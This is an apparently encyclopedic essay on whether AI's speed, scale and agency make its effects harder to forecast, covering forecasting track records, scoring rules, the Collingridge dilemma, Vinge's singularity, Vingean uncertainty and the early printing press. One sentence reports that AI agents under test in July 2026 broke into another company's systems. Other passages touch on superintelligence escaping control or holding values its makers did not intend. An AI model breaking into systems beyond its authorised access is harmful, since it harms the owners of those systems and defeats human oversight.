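# Whether AI's speed and scale make its effects harder to foresee than those of earlier technologies

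## What it means to foresee the effects of a technology

Technology forecasting is the attempt to work out in advance what a new technology will be able to do, when it will arrive and how it will change the societies that adopt it. Governments, companies and armies have done this systematically since about the middle of the twentieth century, with mixed results. Some writers now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) spreads so fast, improves so quickly and acts so independently that the ordinary methods of forecasting will fail. Others answer that any technology changes a society only as fast as people and institutions adopt it, which leaves time to see the effects coming or to correct them. Both sides use words such as "predictable" loosely, and the dispute is hard to settle without knowing what a forecaster was trying to predict and how to judge whether the forecast succeeded.

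### Capabilities, dates and effects

A forecast about a technology may concern a capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. It may instead concern when the capability will arrive, or how it will affect society once people use it. Getting one of these right does not mean getting the others right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's 1964 prediction that in 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, as well as to see the person they were calling. Asimov was right about the capability and not far off on the date. Predicting how such phones would affect newspapers or childhood requires a separate forecast.

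A technology's effects can come long after the capability that makes them possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, treats technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate targets on separate timelines. In a 2023 survey cited in the study, AI researchers gave 2047 as their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, the median was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap may come from the wording, since rephrasing a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The date for full automation was also less stable. It was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, while the date for the capability was 13 years earlier.

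A technology's effects can be direct or indirect. A direct effect is what the technology does when people use it as its makers intended, such as a bomb's blast or a printing press's cheap copies. An indirect effect comes from how people and institutions respond. For example, cars let people travel faster, which led households to move to suburbs and retailers to open out-of-town shops. An engineer can often work out the direct effects from the design, but the indirect effects depend on choices that other people have yet to make, often in response to one another.

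An effect is unforeseen if most people who made forecasts at the time did not predict it, and unforeseeable only if no method or evidence then available could have yielded even a rough prediction. People often call an effect unforeseeable when they mean only that it surprised them. Showing that an effect was unforeseeable is much harder than showing that it was unforeseen, because it requires searching for methods that people could have used but did not. Hindsight can also make an effect look more foreseeable than it was. Among thousands of published guesses about any technology, a few will prove correct, but a correct guess that nobody had grounds to prefer at the time does not show that a method existed.

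### Risk, uncertainty and the outcome nobody has thought of

The American economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where one knows the odds, from uncertainty, where one does not. One of his examples of risk was bottles bursting at a champagne maker. Nobody can predict which bottles will burst, but the proportion is steady, so the maker can treat the losses as a regular business cost. A manufacturer wondering whether the public will want a product unlike any before it has no such proportion to use. Knight called this uncertainty and thought that profit was the reward for bearing it.

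The champagne maker and the manufacturer both know what might happen, but in other cases nobody has thought of the outcome. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) discuss robots that go on learning after they leave the workshop, and call some matters "unknown" rather than merely uncertain. Designers cannot tell what such a robot will learn, what people will use it for or how its presence will change the places where it works. In their view, the full impact of a technology like this becomes apparent only after it enters society. The line between unknown and uncertain is not sharp, though, because someone who can ask what people will use a robot for has already begun to think of answers.

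Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty has also become less sharp, because forecasters now assign probabilities to one-off events. Past frequencies can't supply the probability that a particular country will test a nuclear weapon within five years, but a specialist can still estimate it. Over many such questions, anyone can check whether the events the specialist rated at 70 per cent happened about 70 per cent of the time. But this method only covers outcomes that someone has thought of, because someone has to write each question before it can be forecast.

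### What forecasters rely on

A long-running study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock uses several of the usual methods. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and educated generalists how likely particular states were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether various borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores.

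A forecaster usually starts from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and asks how often the event happened among them. The choice of class can determine the answer. Tetlock and colleagues asked only about countries that might plausibly acquire nuclear weapons, and five of their 42 questions ended with a new declared nuclear power within 25 years, a base rate of 12 per cent. If they had included every country, even Iceland and Fiji, the base rate would have been less than 2 per cent, with three new nuclear powers among some 200 countries. Choosing a reference class is even harder for a new technology, because people disagree about what it resembles.

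Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured trend will continue. It suits quantities with a lot of momentum, such as population. A 1980 forecast reproduced in Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Extrapolation does badly when the trend changes. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who relies heavily on exponential growth, published predictions for 2009 and 2019. According to Karnofsky, the predictions for 2009 were right about as often as wrong, while the false predictions for 2019 outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. As a remedy, the essay *Futurism's Track Record* recommends extrapolating from several of the inputs to innovation, rather than from calendar years alone, and keeping wide ranges on the timing.

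When an outcome depends on people's decisions, forecasters reason from the aims and constraints of those who will decide. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might reproduce most of what their proliferation specialists knew: whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, strikes or economic help could make it stop. The risk is elevated if the answer is yes to the first two and no to the others. In 1997, one forecaster, reasoning roughly this way, concluded that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

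Long-range forecasters also get little feedback. A weather forecaster learns every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right, and adjusts, while someone who makes 25-year forecasts finds out perhaps once in a career, and often never. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or paid for the most prominent long-range forecasting exercises had, as far as he could tell, never gone back to check the forecasts.

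### Scoring a forecast

Checking a forecast fairly takes a stated probability and a rule for comparing it with what happened. A widely used rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability *f* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²

A forecast's score is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability it gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. In 1997 Tetlock's specialists gave Pakistan, on average, a 58 per cent chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within five years, and the generalists gave it 38 per cent. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, so *x* = 1. A forecast of 0.58 therefore scores (0.58 − 1)² ≈ 0.18, and a forecast of 0.38 scores (0.38 − 1)² ≈ 0.38. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25, so the typical generalist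 would have scored better on this question by giving that answer. One question proves little, so researchers average the scores over many.

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 1.0 gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse.

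This method works less well for rare disasters. In 1997 the specialists put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent, and the generalists put it at 13. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if one had been used, and nobody can rerun history to learn which group had the odds right. For such questions Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(*f*) when the event happens, where *f* is the probability the forecaster assigned to it. The penalty grows without limit as *f* approaches zero, so a forecaster who gave a catastrophe almost no chance is penalized heavily if it occurs.

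### The record before AI

Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, but could conclude little. Many were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast said that a central data store "with wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991, but the decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts were precise, but there were no reliable figures to check them against. Few forecasters said how confident they were. Hardly any forecasting exercise included a simple method for comparison, such as a straight-line projection, so a high success rate might mean only that the questions were easy.

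Later researchers accepted some of these defects to get a numerical result. At Karnofsky's request, the research group Arb Research searched about a third of the non-fiction of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions about technology, and Leech (2022) reported the results in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*. The three were famous for entertaining readers, so their later reputation for accuracy did not bias the choice. Karnofsky gives totals for predictions made 30 or more years ahead, and separately counts those that concerned only what technology would be able to do. Subtracting these from the totals leaves the predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

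| Writer | Capability predictions that came true | Economic and cultural predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

The counts leave out predictions that the scorers found ambiguous. All three writers did worse on effects than on capabilities, as one would expect if indirect effects are harder to foresee. But the evidence is weak. Most of the predictions had no date, so the scorers supplied one from the same author's average, and the predictions about society may have been bolder. A 50 per cent hit rate is also hard to interpret without a measure of how difficult the predictions were. Leech thought the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky, who wanted to show that long-range forecasts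 about AI are worth considering, called the record fine. He also cites a 2002 assessment of *The Year 2000*, a celebrated work of professional futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which found about 45 per cent of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as claiming 90 to 95 per cent confidence, which would make their overconfidence a worse fault than the misses.

In Tetlock's earlier work, experts' accuracy declined towards chance as they forecast further ahead. Muehlhauser notes that the decline was smaller than he had assumed when he first heard the claim, made by some readers of that work, that experts do little better than chance beyond five years. In data covering longer periods, the specialists' average Brier score on nuclear proliferation, where a higher score means less accuracy, rose from 0.02 at five years to 0.03 at ten and 0.05 at 25, and the generalists'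 rose from 0.03 to 0.06 and 0.08. On borders, both groups went from 0.06 to 0.07 and then 0.15, so the specialists had no advantage. Even at 25 years, people beat a formula that gave every case the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

These results come from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of success. The results refute the view that nobody can foresee anything 25 years ahead, but they are too few to justify confidence about a fast-moving technology. The difference between the two subjects may matter more than the averages. Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that proliferation was easier to forecast because the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-defined principles, while the politics of border changes does not. The science-fiction writers' results are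 consistent with this. As a rough baseline, then, thoughtful people in the past got about half of their long-range predictions about capabilities right and fewer of those about social effects, and they became less accurate the further ahead they looked.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why a society that foresees a technology's effects poorly may also struggle if it waits for them to appear before acting. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify the effort. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

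*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a new technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as firms deploy it, scale it up and embed it in economic and social life. The same process creates factories, jobs and habits that are hard to undo.

The article *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces the dilemma to assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has power over a technology, and notes that Collingridge criticised it himself. As Genus and Stirling recount it, he advised favouring decisions that people can later correct, and he did not conclude that control was hopeless. Favouring such decisions means keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few large, costly ones, and choosing designs that still work tolerably when someone makes a mistake. Genus and Stirling add that experience with similar decisions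 may help to avoid the biggest mistakes even before anyone understands the technology, which is the reasoning behind using a reference class.

An effect is correctable if people can notice and reverse it before it does lasting damage, whether or not anyone predicted it. The faster an effect develops, the less time they have to do so. A legislature has time to learn about an unforeseen harm that builds up over thirty years, but if the same harm takes only thirty weeks, it may be complete before the first inquiry reports.

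The same questions apply to a printing press, a factory motor, a bomb or a chatbot. What did people predict, and how far ahead? Which effects did they miss? How quickly did those effects arrive, compared with the time people needed to respond? Was a better method available at the time that would have caught what the forecasters missed?

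## Why speed, scale and a new kind of agent might defeat forecasting

The argument that AI will defeat ordinary forecasting has three premises, each of which, if true, would weaken a different forecasting tool. If AI changes the world very fast, forecasters can rely less on extrapolating trends and learning from their mistakes. If millions of copies of one AI system do many kinds of work at once, their failures may not average out. If AI systems act as agents more capable than people, forecasters may not be able to reason from the aims and constraints of whoever is making the decisions. Someone can accept one premise and reject the others. For example, fast change under human direction would make trends harder to extrapolate, but it would not make the motives of the people in charge harder to understand.

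### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that models were using it about ten times more efficiently each year. The number of models of a given ability that could run at once was therefore growing 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 per cent for the number of human researchers.

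Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for both effects, as well as for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and estimates that a century of progress in a decade would take a 10,000-fold increase in AI research effort. In its cautious scenario, which leaves out AI speeding up AI research, effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or nearly ten-million-fold over ten years.

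MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that having to decide within a day would have led to a different and far riskier course.

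A tenfold speed-up would do more than make the same events happen sooner, because people would not think, learn or negotiate ten times faster, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. At ten times the usual speed, fifty years' worth of change would happen during the five years it took to pass a law.

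Fast change would leave people little time to respond even if they had foreseen everything. Whether speed also makes change harder to foresee depends on how forecasting errors grow.

### How errors grow with speed

Suppose that a quantity grows continuously at a rate *r*, so that after *T* years it has multiplied by e^(*rT*). If a forecaster knows the rate only to within *d* either way, the high and low forecasts differ by this factor:

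high forecast ÷ low forecast = e^((*r* + *d*)*T*) ÷ e^((*r* − *d*)*T*) = e^(2*dT*)

If growth is 2 per cent a year, give or take 0.5, the high forecast after ten years is e^0.1, or about 1.1, times the low one. If growth is 20 per cent a year, give or take 5, the high forecast is e^1, or about 2.7, times the low one. The error is a quarter of the growth rate in both cases, but the forecast for faster growth is far less useful.

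However, the formula contains only the error in the growth rate *r*, not the rate itself. A fast trend that people know precisely is as easy to project as a slow one. Even with the larger error, the high and low forecasts are only 10 per cent apart after one year, the same gap as after ten years of slow growth. Speed therefore reduces how far ahead people can forecast, and the harm depends on how far ahead they need to look. Legislators who need five years to pass a law would face forecasts about 5 per cent apart in the slow case and 65 per cent apart in the fast one.

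The figures for AI are much more extreme. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), combines three annual growth rates: about 1.5-fold for computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold for spending on hardware, and threefold for the efficiency of AI algorithms. Multiplied together, they come to roughly tenfold a year. The trends have been steady for a decade or more, which makes them good candidates for extrapolation. But some estimates put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at sixfold a year. Over ten years, threefold growth multiplies efficiency by about 59,000 and sixfold growth by about 60 million, more than a thousand times as much. Genewein and colleagues warn that under such growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", and the median forecast may be of little use to someone making a decision.

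A forecast of computing power also covers only an input, not capabilities or effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolate inputs confidently enough to predict a century of progress in a decade, so they can't consistently hold that speed defeats all extrapolation. But they doubt that anyone could say what that century of progress would contain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have come close to foreseeing many of the next century's main challenges and ideas. About half of the predictions that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein made about capabilities came true. That record is compatible with the paper's claim, because it covers only the predictions they made, and nobody counted how many important developments they failed to predict.

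Faster change lets forecasters check their predictions sooner but gives them less time to learn from their mistakes. A forecaster who would once have waited 25 years to learn whether a prediction was right might wait only two and a half. But people still need time to work out why a forecast failed, and by then the conditions that caused the failure may have gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that institutions that learn by trial and error over a human lifetime will be too slow. They also think that AI systems could outdo the best human forecasters, which would speed up forecasting, although officials would still have to trust the forecasts and act on them.

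### Many copies and many uses

Forecasters often depend on errors cancelling out. Knight's champagne maker could plan for a steady loss because one bottle bursting did not make the others burst. Copies of a single AI model share the same flaws, so they may all fail in the same circumstances.

Suppose that each day a company runs a million copies of a model, each handling one customer's request, and that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the company can expect about 10,000 a day, give or take a hundred or so. Now suppose instead that the copies share a flaw that causes a serious mistake for all million customers on one day in a hundred, and for none of them on other days. The average is still 10,000 mistakes a day, but the company can no longer use it to predict how many will happen on a given day.

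Most real cases would fall between these two. If *p* is the chance that a copy fails, *N* the number of copies and *ρ* the correlation between the failures of any two copies, the variance of the share that fails is

*p*(1 − *p*) × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*]

Adding copies shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a small trial, raises the typical spread in the company's daily number of mistakes from about 100 to about 10,000.

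Copies of ordinary software can already fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. AI models do a wider range of work than a security program does, so a shared flaw could turn up in more places. But customers use models from competing companies and give them different tasks, which makes failures less correlated. A test of one copy also reveals something about all the others, and the developer can repair every copy at once, so such failures may be correctable even if they are hard to forecast.

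Scale also makes forecasting harder because a single model has many uses. A printing press copies text, a factory motor drives machinery and a bomb destroys. An AI model can write persuasive messages, help design a medicine and find security flaws in software, and these uses may affect one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI persuasion could damage the public reasoning a society needs to deal with its other problems. They also note that merging advanced AI projects into one might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety while concentrating power in fewer hands. Specialists in weapons, media and industry could each forecast their own field accurately and still miss such effects.

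It is also unclear which earlier technologies forecasters should compare AI with, because it has so many uses. But earlier technologies had more than one use too. Electricity carried telegraph messages before it drove factory motors, and nuclear physics led to power stations and cancer treatments as well as bombs. AI has a wider range of uses than any of these, which makes forecasting its effects harder but not a new kind of problem.

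### Vinge's opaque wall

The argument from agency goes back to the early days of computing. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In the 1960s the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. It would be the last invention they needed to make, he wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell them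 how to control it.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted both men and concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would make the future much harder to predict. Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, expected such intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected a break with the past because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can imagine the results of an action before trying it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that could do this at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their job was to describe future technology in detail. They had once placed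 the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present.

Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary technical progress. He thought that such progress, without superhuman minds, would produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". His argument therefore depends on superhuman intelligence rather than speed. It is also compatible with new technology being absorbed slowly, the point on which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI as a "normal technology". Vinge thought a machine of the kind Good described would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

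The historian Yuval Noah Harari applies the distinction between tools and agents to existing AI. In *Nexus* (2024), he argues that a knife or a bomb does not decide whom to kill, whereas AI can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself. This claim is more modest than Vinge's, because a system can choose its own steps without being cleverer than people. By 2026 there was good evidence for Harari's claim. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI autonomously found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

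An agent can still be predictable. Forecasters deal with agents whenever they predict what a government or a company will do. Tetlock's proliferation specialists often did well at this, but they could draw on each state's history and on a general understanding of how people respond to danger. An AI system has a short history, and its aims come from a training process that its developers understand imperfectly. However, people decide which tasks to give it and which computers it may use, so a forecaster can reason about those people's choices. Forecasting becomes harder as people leave more of these decisions to the system.

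### What a stronger player leaves predictable

An observer can sometimes predict the result of a more capable agent's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves, which is known as Vingean uncertainty. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has used chess to illustrate this. If a keen amateur watches the world champion play a beginner, the amateur can't reliably predict the champion's moves, since anyone who could do that could play as well as the champion. But the amateur can be almost certain that the champion will win.

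The rating system used in chess puts a number on the confidence. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, then, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91, and a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 0.99. As the stronger player improves, an amateur becomes less able to predict that player's moves but more able to predict who will win.

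The amateur's confidence depends on knowing what the champion wants. If the champion has decided to let a child win, the prediction fails. It also depends on fixed rules and a complete list of possible results, which chess has and society does not. The amateur also can't say which pieces will be captured along the way. Similarly, someone might correctly predict that an AI agent will raise a company's profits without knowing which workers, customers or competitors will be harmed. Under Vingean uncertainty, an agent's intended result is therefore fairly predictable, but many of its side effects are not, and side effects were already the hardest part of technology forecasting.

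Designers of AI face the same problem when they build a system more capable than themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes their aim as being able to trust the system to use its intelligence in pursuit of their goals, without predicting exactly what it will do. Standard decision theory has trouble representing this kind of trust because it assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and who could therefore work out an agent's best plan in advance on learning that the agent would act rationally. Formal results cover only limited cases, such as agents that stop at an acceptable outcome instead of looking for the best one. The amateur watching the champion has no formal proof either, but chess ratings summarise the results of many games. Nobody has a comparable record for superhuman agents acting in the world.

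Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that no person can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do to achieve its goals, even if the person knows those goals. His proof, which also appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is by contradiction. If someone could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no one can accurately predict its decisions.

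This argument shows only that a person can't predict every decision the system makes. Nobody needs superhuman intelligence to predict that a machine playing to win will give checkmate when it can do so in one move, and *On Controllability of AI* accepts that people may still do better than chance. The proof also has a gap, because someone with a copy of the system could in principle run it first and read off the answer without being as smart as the system. Running the copy might be slow or expensive, and the real system might face circumstances that the copy never met, but these practical obstacles don't close the gap in the logic.

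### Unpredictability without an explosion

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Three Major Singularity Schools* separates three ideas that people often conflate under the word "singularity". The first is the intelligence explosion, in which smarter minds design still smarter minds. The second is the "event horizon", the idea that nobody can predict the future after smarter-than-human minds appear, because that would require being as smart as they are. Neither implies the other. A single superhuman system that never improved itself might still make unpredictable decisions, and an intelligence explosion might have a predictable result if people knew what the machines were trying to achieve. The third idea, that technology will keep accelerating along a smooth curve, contradicts the strong form of the event horizon, because extending the curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human minds is a prediction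 about what follows.

Critics had made a similar point in 1998, in replies to Vinge collected by the economist Robin Hanson. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that progress might become extremely fast and that superintelligence might arrive, but doubted that unpredictability would follow. He argued that if nobody could know anything about the world afterwards, nobody would have a reason to prefer one route there over another. He expected the makers' values to guide a superintelligence's actions, unless they had made a serious mistake. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that an uncertain event need not be unpredictable. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would win, but there were good reasons to think it very likely. Nielsen also pointed out that any mind must obey the laws of physics, which appear to forbid signals faster than light.

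Hanson objected to the comparison with animals. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly at all, a limitation people do not have. He thought the future would become harder to foresee with distance, as it usually does, but saw no point beyond which foresight would be impossible. Vinge did not treat the future after superhuman intelligence as wholly unforeseeable either. The same 1993 article suggests that a world run by superhuman minds would still have many uses for machines of about human intelligence.

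These replies refute the claim that nothing can be known about a world with superhuman agents, but they answer less well the worry that people may not know what those agents want. Bostrom's prediction depends on a superintelligence having the values its makers intended, just as the amateur's prediction depends on the champion trying to win. If the makers fail to instil those values without realising it, a forecaster who reasons from them will make wrong predictions with confidence.

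### Popper on future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of human knowledge strongly influences it and no scientific method can predict what people will come to know. The claim about knowledge is close to a matter of logic, since anyone who could have explained in 1900 how a nuclear chain reaction works would have discovered it then. Popper's argument concerns human discoveries, so it gives a reason to doubt long-range forecasts even without superhuman minds.

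Popper argued that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results in advance. AI forecasters might see further than human ones, but they still could not foresee everything they or their successors would discover.

The argument applies to the printing press and the steam engine as much as to AI. It also leaves much that forecasters can predict. Popper accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under certain conditions. People can predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. For decades, chipmakers planned for the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling, even though they did not yet know how to achieve the later doublings. AI may worsen the problem Popper described by speeding up the growth of knowledge, so that more of what matters in ten years will depend on things nobody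 knows today. This would make AI different from earlier technologies only in degree.

### A dispute about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the wider dispute is more about the philosophy of history than about machines. They divide participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. The two camps disagree about whether intelligence requires biology, how far ahead it makes sense to forecast, and whether technological growth will accelerate, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini think science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions.

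Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis have long argued over whether technological progress as a whole will level off. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but believes that new technologies take over from old ones and so keep overall progress exponential. Modis thinks overall progress will follow an S-curve too. The two curves look much alike in their early stages, so early data can't be used to tell them apart, and each man relies on a general view of how history works. Forecasts based on S-curves have also failed. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent of the population, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent.

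Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of proof on people who are certain that AI will transform society, because they need confident answers to all of these questions. That is fair for forecasts decades ahead. Over shorter periods, facts about machines can settle disagreements that seemed to be about outlook. For example, Fisher and Severini report the economist Daron Acemoglu's concern that AI trained on human behaviour might only replicate it. By the autumn of 2026, AI had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, a result that human mathematicians had not managed to prove.

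They also trace the transformationalist view back to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on how quickly coal output was doubling. In a 1909 essay included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years had led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would last √300 years, or about 17.5, and end in 1917. An "ethereal" phase would last √17.5 years, or about four, and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Change would speed up as the phases shortened, until the twentieth century looked on a graph like "a straight line to infinity".

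Adams then considered what would happen if the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, and found that thought would reach its limit in about 2025 instead of 1921. He called the difference negligible. It was negligible next to 90,000 years, but for a reader in 1909 it meant a wait of 116 years instead of 12. Adams also could not say what would come after the limit. Thought might enter a long stationary period, or people might gain control of forces on a cosmic scale. He had chosen his rule of squares largely for convenience, and it had produced both dates, so 2025 is less prescient than it can look now.

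## The printing press

Adams could derive almost any date from a law of history, so the records of particular technologies are better evidence. Printing changed how people communicate, and historians can trace its effects over two centuries. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, found that 205 of Europe's 1,811 cities had presses by 1500.

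### What contemporaries expected

Most people who recorded their first impressions of printing were pleased. In 1455 Aeneas Sylvius Piccolomini, who later became pope, wrote to a Spanish cardinal about some unbound sheets of a printed Bible, probably Gutenberg's. Piccolomini found no errors in the text, could read it without glasses, and had heard that more than a hundred copies were finished. In *Divine Art, Infernal Machine*, the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein found far more praise than rejection in the fifteenth century. Critics complained mostly about careless or greedy printers rather than printing itself.

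People expected books to become cheaper and more uniform. In 1468 Giovanni Andrea Bussi, a bishop who edited books for a press in Rome, told Pope Paul II that prices had fallen by 80 per cent and that even a pauper could now acquire books, according to the website History of Information. Bussi had books to sell, but his figure was not far from Dittmar's estimate that prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Churchmen also hoped that printing would standardise worship, since local differences between prayer books had long troubled them, as Eisenstein notes. Kawohl's *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg* discusses an early attempt, a privilege that the bishop granted in 1479 for a printed book of daily prayers.

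According to Eisenstein, Vespasiano da Bisticci, a manuscript dealer who closed his shop when printing came to Florence, was probably the most celebrated opponent of printing. Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492. He objected that words on parchment would last a thousand years but a paper book two hundred at most, and that some works would never reach a printer. History of Information's *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage* points out that he had the tract printed in 1494 and used cheap printed books to enlarge his abbey's library. Brann (1979), in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, counts him among the keenest advocates of printing. Trithemius was right that some works would stay in manuscript but wrong about paper, since copies of his own tract have survived for more than 500 years. He also considered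 only how long a single copy would last, although a text that exists in hundreds of copies can survive the loss of most of them.

Some church officials expected printing to cause trouble. In 1470 the humanist bishop Niccolò Perotti, angry about errors in Bussi's edition of Pliny, proposed that the pope have books checked before printing. Others worried about religion. In 1485 the Archbishop of Mainz banned the translation of Latin and Greek works into German and their sale in his territory. The University of Bern's *Media change* describes a fear in the church that heresy would reach "uneducated and naïve laymen", who might then think themselves cleverer than their priests. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI required church approval for printing, according to History of Information's *Pope Alexander VI Confirms & Expands Censorship*. In May 1515 Pope Leo X issued a stricter decree, the Fifth Lateran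 Council's *On printing books*. In it he complained of books that "promote errors in faith" and warned that the evil might grow, according to History of Information.

Despite these fears, the church generally favoured the press before 1517, according to research by the book historian Cristina Dondi described in the magazine Pulp. She also found that some nuns worked as printers and that Bibles were already on sale in Italian, Dutch, French and other languages.

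### Two centuries of effects

Some of the effects took far longer to appear than the presses took to spread.

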